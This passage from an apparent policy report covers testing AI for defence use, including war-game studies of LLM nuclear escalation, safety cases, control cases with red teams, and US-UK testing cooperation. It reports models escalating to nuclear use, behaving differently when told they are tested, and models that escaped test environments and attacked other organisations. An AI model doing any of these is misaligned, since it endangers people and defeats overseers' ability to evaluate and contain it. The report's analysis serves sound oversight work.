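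The experiment is stronger evidence that settings matter than that the danger is gone. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten simulations for each change. By the same reasoning as with the 300 reports, a model that takes no nuclear action in ten games could still use nuclear weapons in up to a quarter of games.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear use with larger models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each model crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. These percentages do not measure the models' preferences alone,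 because the deadlines came with particular scenarios and the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, got a much calmer result. They asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

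Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest may come from the rival, the accumulated history or the wider choice of actions. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the choice of test matters, and a ministry that read only one of them could have misjudged the model.

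Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language used in a nuclear crisis scenario, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

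### Does the test change the answer?

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

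That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in every model. It also changed the most influential factor from the chance of success, which mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, to civilian casualties, which mattered most for 12 with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was no clear overall rise in the weight they gave to civilian casualties.

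Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Few real evaluators would announce their purpose so bluntly, but models can pick up subtler signs of a test. An army's acceptance trial could have the same problem as a civilian evaluation, so a cautious tester would slip some test cases into ordinary work and compare the results.

### The AI Model Arena

The British Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena follows the civilian practice of testing many models side by side on shared benchmarks. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a planned platform that would assess up to 100 models at once, using criteria that draw on the ministry's directive JSP 936. The Centre hoped to have it running by March 2026.

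The idea for the Arena grew out of earlier trials by the Royal Navy, the company Advai and a Home Office unit that helps public bodies with data problems. A civilian part of government therefore helped bring the method into defence, but the launch announcement describes no role for UK AISI, so the Arena is not proof of that institute's influence.

The Arena addresses one of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaints, because the ministry sets defence tasks instead of general puzzles. The announcement says the tool is meant to come before "more comprehensive testing" of the chosen models, but also that it will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That seems unlikely for anything that depends on operators, networks or a live opponent.

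The later tests are also worth keeping for a statistical reason. Suppose 100 models each attempt 200 tasks, and every model has a true accuracy of 90%. By luck alone, the best will score about 95%. A buyer who trusted that score would expect too much of the model in service. The Arena also gives suppliers feedback, which helps them improve their models but lets them tune a model to the test. Fresh tasks at the next stage would deal with both problems. But the announcement sets no minimum score, so the best supplier in a weak field could still go through.

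### What carries over

Test software transfers easily between civilian and military evaluations. FitzGerald and colleagues built their refusal tests with Inspect, a free toolkit from UK AISI, although nobody required a military supplier to use it. This is a simple example of spillover, at least on the supplier's side. They still had to adapt the method. When an AI judge classified the answers by itself, the violent content triggered the judge's own safeguards, and it marked many full answers as refusals. They got better results by first searching for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only the answers that contained them to the judge.

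Security testing should carry over well too. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that commercial and military versions of a model are not properly separated, so an attacker who tampers with the commercial version may reach the military one. For the same reason, a weakness a civilian institute finds in the commercial model is probably also in the army's copy. The army would still have to test its own additions, such as the link between the assistant and a database of agents' names.

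Methods for measuring uncertainty are perhaps the most useful part of civilian evaluations for a military to borrow. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options, changing the country, reporting refusals and checking whether the fixed options exclude answers a model would otherwise give. None of these steps depends on civilian data, so an army could apply them all to secret scenarios without showing the scenarios to outsiders.

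Civilian test scores transfer poorly to military use. They depend on how rare targets are, how much the army has compressed the model and what its staff have written in the prompt. Elbaum and Panter more than halved an escalation score by adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each configured system tested separately. The pass marks don't transfer either, because the same refusal can earn credit in one setting and lose it in the other.

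Civilian evaluations are weakest at measuring how people use the system. None of these benchmarks or war games measured what officers did with a model's advice, such as whether they caught its mistakes or stopped checking after a long run of good answers. An army would have to test this with its own staff, on its own networks and under realistic time pressure.

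## Can safety cases carry over from civilian AI to defence?

A defence ministry can borrow the safety case method from civilian AI, but it can't reuse a finished civilian case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer's evidence about its model stays useful when an army buys the model, but it doesn't cover the army's documents, staff or rules, which are the source of much of the danger. British defence has long experience of safety cases, including one notorious failure.

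### Claim, argument, evidence and context

In a safety case for a train's brakes, the *claim* might be that they will stop the train before the next signal. The *evidence* is brake tests and maintenance records. The *argument* is the reason those tests support the claim, for instance that the engineers used the heaviest train the operator runs. The *context* is the conditions the case assumes, such as a maximum speed and no ice on the rails. If the operator starts running trains in the far north, where rails can ice over, the case no longer holds, even though the test results are still true.

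A safety case gives an outsider more to assess than a folder of test reports does, because a critic can accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. Authors normally divide a large claim into smaller ones until a test or calculation can support each one. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links the main claim at the top to the evidence at the bottom.

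Safety cases are hard to make for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI has none of these. Of the several types of claim the paper distinguishes, an army could probably defend claims about the constraints on a system more easily than claims about its capabilities. For example, engineers can show that the computer running a model has no internet connection, but nobody can prove from the model's design that its summaries will be accurate.

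### From reactors to aircraft and back

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Regulatory reform*, by the engineering consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Other industries mostly adopted them after accidents. Barrell (1992), who ran Britain's offshore safety regulator, writes that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people, changed how the country controlled dangerous sites on land. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, his office developed regulations requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Nuclear practice also shaped how software was checked. Bloomfield and Bishop describe how a European working group wrote guidance from the late 1970s that later went into an international standard.

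Defence adopted safety cases later than civilian industry did. A British defence standard called for safety cases for critical software in the 1990s, but the wider military safety-case regime began only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

Some ideas about safety cases have since moved from defence to civilian fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on frontier AI, uses the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe", which is almost identical to the British military definition in Defence Standard 00-56. That definition also appears in a footnote to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers by Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the Nimrod accident. He had already taken the lessons of the accident to the oil industry in 2013, in a speech published as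 the Judiciary of England and Wales' *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*. A ministry that adopts safety cases for AI would therefore be taking back a method that its own engineers helped to develop.

### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write and share safety cases for their models, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. UK AISI had begun working on the idea that year. Its researchers helped write a template for an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a model can't do serious harm in cyber-attacks even if someone tries to make it. Such an argument no longer holds once models become capable enough to do that harm.

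In January 2025, researchers from the institute and the non-profit Redwood Research sketched a "control" case, which holds even if the model is trying to cause harm. Whoever makes the case has to show that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the model. To test this, a red team plays a hostile model and tries to get past the restrictions. In a later sketch, the institute argued that developers might train a model to be honest by having copies of it debate each other.

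These safety cases have the same gap that Khlaaf and Myers West found in developers' tests, because they don't cover a model that follows instructions but leaves a clinic out of a summary.

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing how a developer would run such a system. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone who did not write the safety case writes a "dissent report" identifying weaknesses in it, and the training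 team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company is supposed to pause every run that depends on that case. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them.

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safety cases as part of the company's process and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the company trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

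Each of the three stages is a different context. Evidence that a sandbox contains a model during training doesn't show that the model is safe for employees to use, so OpenAI reviews the model again. By the same logic, a military headquarters is a fourth context, and a model that has passed all three reviews still needs a safety case for use there.

OpenAI's recent history also shows why the dissent report matters. Executives ignored two employees who warned them about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The company has since invited four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*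 includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before she co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, an example of how ideas move from a civilian institute to a supplier. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, she and two other dismissed employees, Korbak and Balesni, write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. This is one side of an employment dispute, but dissent reports are of little use if staff fear losing their jobs for writing them.

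### A safety case for the intelligence assistant

Suppose the army wants its targeting staff to use the AI assistant's summaries of intelligence reports when deciding which buildings or vehicles to propose for a strike. A safety case for this use might run as follows (the numbers are invented).

*Context.* One headquarters uses one fixed version of the model on a closed network to produce 300 summaries a day. The assistant does not recommend targets, and staff must open the original report before proposing one.

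*Main claim.* At most one summary in 500 contains a serious error that the staff fail to catch. A serious error is one that could lead them to strike the wrong thing or misjudge the harm to civilians. (The claim covers mistakes only. Commanders and lawyers still have to judge whether an intended strike is right.)

*Argument.* The rate of uncaught errors is the rate at which the assistant makes them, multiplied by the share that the staff miss. Both have to be low in this headquarters. An enemy must also be unable to raise the error rate at will, and the army must have counted the right things as serious. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence:

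| Smaller claim | What a civilian evaluator could supply | What only the military can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom makes serious errors | Error rates on public documents, including garbled or incomplete ones | Error rates on the headquarters' own secret reports |
| An enemy can't steer the summaries | Tests with planted instructions, and checks on the security of the model | Tests of the army's network and of who can feed reports into it |
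| Staff catch most of the errors that remain | Perhaps studies of civilian office workers | Trials with targeting staff under realistic time pressure |
| The summaries keep every detail that matters | General checks for missing facts | The rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force |

Suppose a civilian evaluator finds serious errors in 1% of summaries of public documents. The army's staff caught nine in ten errors during an unhurried demonstration, so the army assumes they will always catch that share. On that assumption, one summary in 1,000 contains an uncaught error, which is half the permitted rate, so the safety case looks sound.

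But the headquarters' reports are full of abbreviations and hedged judgements, and the assistant makes serious errors in 4% of them. During an offensive, the staff stop opening the originals and catch only half of these errors. As a result, 2% of summaries contain an uncaught error, which is ten times the limit. That is six a day, when the army expected about two a week. The civilian evaluator made no mistake, but the army wrongly assumed that public documents and a quiet afternoon were similar enough to the headquarters' own reports and an offensive.

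Without the second kind of evidence, the army would have only a test score, not a safety case. It would have no figure for its own reports or staff, so the 1% result would put no limit on uncaught errors.

The rules of engagement can even change the civilian error rate, because they affect which errors count as serious. Suppose the rules require two independent sources before a strike. If two reports come from the same informant and a summary leaves out his code number, one source looks like two. A civilian marker who doesn't know the rule would pass that summary, so the true rate of serious errors on public documents might have been higher than 1%.

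Once the army has found the gap, it could test its staff properly, although it would need about 1,500 summaries with no uncaught errors to support a limit of one in 500. It could also narrow the context so that the assistant decides only the order in which staff read the original reports. Writing the argument down could therefore change what the army does.

### The aircraft with a safety case

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The fire resulted from design flaws that went back decades, not from enemy action.

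The Nimrod also had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The summary concludes that a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

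In his later speech, Haddon-Cave said that those who prepared the safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss played no part in the work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. He said it was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

This is very similar to the gap in the intelligence example. The writers had plenty of design documents but little information from the crews and engineers who knew how the old aircraft behaved after years of leaks and heavy use. They also tended to assume that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave complained that people generally wrote military safety cases to show that equipment was safe, when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument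 was sound.

Civilian industry already knew about these problems. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, had heard an inspector call safety cases written by outside consultants "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors chased paper trails. The military had adopted safety cases from civilian industry but missed these warnings, and the Nimrod safety case, begun in 2001, repeated the mistakes.

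Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. He recommended that the ministry bring the work in-house, give front-line staff a major role in it, and maintain one short document for each type of aircraft throughout its life. He proposed that safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted to rename the safety case the "Risk Case", defined as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The old name stayed in use, but in 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and run aircraft.

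His call for short documents will be hard to follow when the safety case covers an AI system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases can become long because they analyse both the whole system and its components. A frontier model adds more material. A sensible compromise would be to put the main argument for the intelligence assistant in a few pages that a targeting officer could read, and keep the test results elsewhere.

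### Independent in name

According to the summary of Haddon-Cave's review, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, a team inside the ministry did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review criticised all three, and found that QinetiQ had not read the manufacturer's reports before it gave its support. Outsourcing therefore seems to have been only part of the problem, although Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer.

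So the project had an independent adviser but received no independent challenge. To challenge a safety case, a reviewer has to read the evidence, know enough about the work to question it, and be able to delay the decision. The recommendation to work in-house doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns who writes the safety case. Haddon-Cave also cited safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that a project needs one person with the skill to build the argument and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is too often missing.

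Nuclear power separates the two roles more firmly. The operator writes the safety case, and inspectors from a civilian regulator assess it with guides such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). No civilian regulator can do the same for military AI. After the ministry published its AI strategy in 2022, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues suggested a substitute in their paper *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. Under their "three lines" model, one group owns a risk, a second oversees it and a third gives independent assurance, with some scrutiny from outside the ministry. They also warned that the ministry's existing safety regimes would often be inadequate for modern AI.

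### Who could do the checking?

Few people in Britain have the combination of skills, access and independence needed to check a safety case like the one for the intelligence assistant. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied this shortage for the Alan Turing Institute in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, using published material and 15 interviews with officials and companies in late 2025. With so few interviews, the study is better evidence of what kinds of problem exist than of how common they are.

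The intelligence agencies are the most advanced. They adopted AI early, when few companies offered to test it, and built up their own staff. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, keeps records of its models in a tool called Bailo. Each record goes through a technical review and then a policy review. GCHQ has released the tool publicly, which is another example of a method moving from secret to civilian use.

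The armed forces are further behind. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in testing generally but called AI assurance in defence "nascent". The ministry has its own trials unit and responsible AI officers, but it lacks technical staff and secure computers. One official said colleagues saw assurance as standing still and thinking about a problem, which they valued less than "running toward delivery".

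Private assurance firms could fill part of the gap immediately. Several interviewees called them critical to defence, and some officials wanted outside tests because suppliers were assessing their own systems. But the firms often can't see the training data or learn how the forces will use a system, which puts them mostly in the civilian column of the table above. Many also concentrate on frontier AI, while the forces need help with a wider range of systems. No scheme yet certifies the firms, so a ministry with few experts of its own has trouble telling a good one from a bad one. The civilian technology department has plans for certification and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

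A public test laboratory could develop expertise for many agencies to share. Karner and colleagues caution that it might become a bottleneck, and that a national AI laboratory without a defence focus could just test commercial models one at a time. UK AISI's work on frontier models would have the same limit if a ministry treated it as a full safety case.

One official wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, companies to test against them, and the government to validate the results itself or through another firm. This looks like the best option for the intelligence assistant. The army would decide what counts as a serious error, a civilian evaluator would test the model, and testers with security clearance would repeat the tests on secret reports and watch staff use the assistant.

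The arrangement would still depend on the last check being real. The pool of cleared companies is small, and the same ones recur. QinetiQ, the adviser in the Nimrod case, now runs testing at 16 ministry sites under a long-term agreement. A firm with such a large contract has a reason not to upset its customer, though that is not evidence that its work today is poor. Karner and colleagues also found that some buyers assume every system the government has bought has already been through assurance, much as people once assumed about the Nimrod.

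## What happens when AI safety institutes and defence agencies test models together?

Joint testing gives defence and intelligence agencies early access to commercial models and help from skilled testers, and it gives civilian institutes the secret knowledge that some of their tests require. Nearly all the joint work that governments have described concerns what an enemy or a criminal could do with a model. There is no public case of a civilian institute testing how its own country's armed forces use models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order gave the leading role in testing models' hacking skills to the National Security Agency (NSA), the DoD's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

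### The American taskforce

The main American link is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024. Members develop test methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the agencies that joined at the start. The DoD took part through its central AI office and the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health joined too. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

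Testing models for nuclear risks shows why the agencies need each other. Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot could help someone design a warhead. A civilian evaluator can question the model but can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, because the correct answer is secret. A weapons scientist at an Energy Department laboratory can tell the difference, but she may never have tried to get a language model past its safeguards.

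Developers supply the models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testers want that version because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked in that test, and a thief or a clever user may get round them. Staff from other agencies can join an evaluation and give feedback through TRAINS, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

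NIST has not said how many of those 40 evaluations involved defence staff or classified networks, or what the developers changed afterwards. The Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about the agreements that same month without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

### The British links

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* names UK AISI as a partner alongside GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory Dstl and several universities. The government initially put in £8.22 million, not a lot for so many partners. Three months later it announced that UK AISI would also work directly with Dstl on the risks of frontier AI. It is hard to establish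 from public sources what the two have done together since.

The evidence about intelligence agencies is better. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to it through UK AISI, a civilian institute. The American arrangement was less orderly. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) found that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre both had access that month, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not.

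UK AISI is also much bigger. According to Transformer, it has more than three times the staff of the American centre and almost six times the funding, which is about $15 million this year for the American centre. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director. The director's contacts at GCHQ could help the institute influence the agency, though the director may also bring GCHQ's way of thinking about risk to the institute.

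### Testing for threats and testing one's own use

Officials use the term "national security testing" both for threat testing, which checks whether somebody could use a model to harm the country, and for testing whether their own forces can rely on a model.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, is a threat test. Its 600 questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. According to FedScoop, the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be used for harm. That finding is useful to an official worried about chemical attacks, but it doesn't help an army find out whether its assistant drops the word "unconfirmed" from intelligence summaries.

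If a test shows that a model easily breaks into computer networks, testers looking for threats will see a danger, but the NSA may want that model for its own operators. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* relays a New York Times report that the agency has been trying out Mythos, using it to test the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA is testing the model for its own use, and no civilian institute is known to have taken part.

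TRAINS's list of subjects includes "conventional military capabilities", a phrase NIST did not define. It probably refers to whether a model could help an enemy with ordinary weapons, rather than to the second kind of testing, because the announcement also mentions preventing adversaries from misusing American technology.

The closest public case is a joint research programme by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Science Foundation and CAISSI, which aims to make AI reliable enough for military missions (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). University teams will get access to frontier models and the computers to run them. To choose the problems, the organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

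The army with the intelligence assistant would recognise several of those problems. Researchers are to develop provenance records that show a user exactly which version of a system is running and what has changed since the last one, so that an update doesn't invalidate an earlier test without the user noticing. Another problem is how to contain an AI agent that works across several levels of secrecy, so that it can't leak the contents of a secret document into an ordinary one. DARPA also concedes that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in the real world, partly because a capable agent may learn that it is being tested. The agency wants evaluations that do predict this and can serve as evidence in an assurance case.

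If the research succeeds, it could change how the DoD tests its systems, and CAISSI would have had useful influence by helping to choose the questions. But the research has only begun, and nobody in the programme is responsible for testing systems that troops already use.

Secrecy could be hiding cases of the second kind, but the formal division of work suggests otherwise. CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a summary of the annual defence act, Congress has told the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards for public models that run in classified environments. The NSA has a *Super Intelligence Security Center* to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Testing of the government's own military use of AI seems to stay with the military and the spy agencies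 by design.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

In May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 2 June President Trump largely settled the dispute in the spy agencies' favour with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

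The order gave the Treasury, Homeland Security (acting through CISA) and the DoD (acting through the NSA) 60 days to set up a scheme. Under the scheme, they develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days may end well before the public gets the model. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

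NIST has a small part in the scheme. The three departments consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design it. But the order does not name NIST among the bodies that the NSA director consults before designating a model, and it doesn't mention CAISSI. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not the biological and chemical risks that CAISSI also studies.

Only part of the scheme is voluntary. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA can label a model based on tests that its developer has never seen. The government shares the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

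An earlier draft set the period of access at 90 days. Trump refused to sign that version in May because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said that cutting the period to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow or a major developer stays out.

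### From the order to a secret framework

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. The centre was expected to keep testing for the government. Some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report.

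The pause was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2. It found that the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 was already public, so the assessment revealed nothing about an unreleased American model.

Events in June also made it harder to believe that developers' cooperation is voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies now comply because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.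 The administration has since lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models, and two cases in one summer are not yet a system, but they make ignoring a government request look risky for a developer.

CAISSI had little say in this, although it was part of the department that imposed the controls. According to Transformer, its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the tests had little influence on the decision. The NSA did not have full control either. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, Defense One reported.

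The administration finished the testing scheme at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that officials would discuss the tests with companies but had not yet given details of the metrics or how they would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, so there was little doubt that such tests were needed.

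The White House then told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is an odd gap in a scheme about hackers, because they can download these models and remove the safeguards. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models partly fill this gap.

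Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

The framework was still secret in the autumn, and according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish it. The large companies had been able to read the rules, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, so the two criticisms are not independent.) If the framework does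 forbid sharing, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models, and British intelligence agencies could lose the access they get through the institute.

### Why cooperate?

Neither side could easily do this work alone. A centre with $15 million a year can't build a nuclear laboratory or hire a large staff with security clearances. Defence agencies have the laboratories and cleared staff, but they compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models.

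Developers may also find a standards agency easier to trust. Handing over a model without safeguards is riskier for an AI company when the recipient's work includes breaking into foreign networks. Republican senator Ted Budd made a similar argument in a June letter that praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and called NIST's team a trusted resource for American AI companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research as far as possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

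The best argument for cooperation as a way to improve military practice is probably that defence staff learn from it. An NSA or Pentagon tester who works on a joint evaluation sees how civilian evaluators repeat questions, report refusals and estimate uncertainty. She can later use these methods on secret systems that CAISI will never see. TRAINS could also do for AI what the joint taskforce did for the cybersecurity standards of 2014, but it has not published a common set of tests that the DoD has agreed to follow.

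### A "clean chit"

Critics worry that defence agencies will gain a civilian institute's approval without much scrutiny. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and announced the work with Dstl, the AI Now Institute published a response by its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025). She welcomed the signs that UK AISI might investigate frontier models in defence, because such models have security weaknesses and an enemy might extract sensitive training data from them. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

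This worry is reasonable because the two kinds of testing are easy to confuse. An officer who hears that the AI Security Institute has tested a model may not ask whether it tested the model's ability to help make chemical weapons or its accuracy in summarising intelligence. There is no public example of a ministry fielding a system based on a UK AISI threat test, so the danger remains hypothetical.

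UK AISI sees unreleased models because developers allow it to. If her remedy fully insulated it from industry, the institute might see only models already on sale. Parliament could avoid this trade-off by giving the institute a legal right of access to unreleased models.

### Does urgency lower the threshold?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue more broadly that the supposed arms race with China is lowering the level of safety people demand of military AI. Their argument rests on the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. The idea comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. He thought engineers could estimate whether a reactor met such a limit, but that in a democracy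 they should not set it.

Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. In the first, a year's disability for one person is worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people. In the second, the two are equal because only the total matters. Starr thought democracies used a mixture, while military organisations and autocracies leaned towards counting only the total. A planner who does so will find it easier to accept severe harm to a few people in return for a military advantage.

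Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Starr did this work during a real nuclear arms race and still insisted on publicly acceptable limits. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using a much more doubtful race to justify systems that would fail the established limits. They argue that these technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to elected bodies and regulators.

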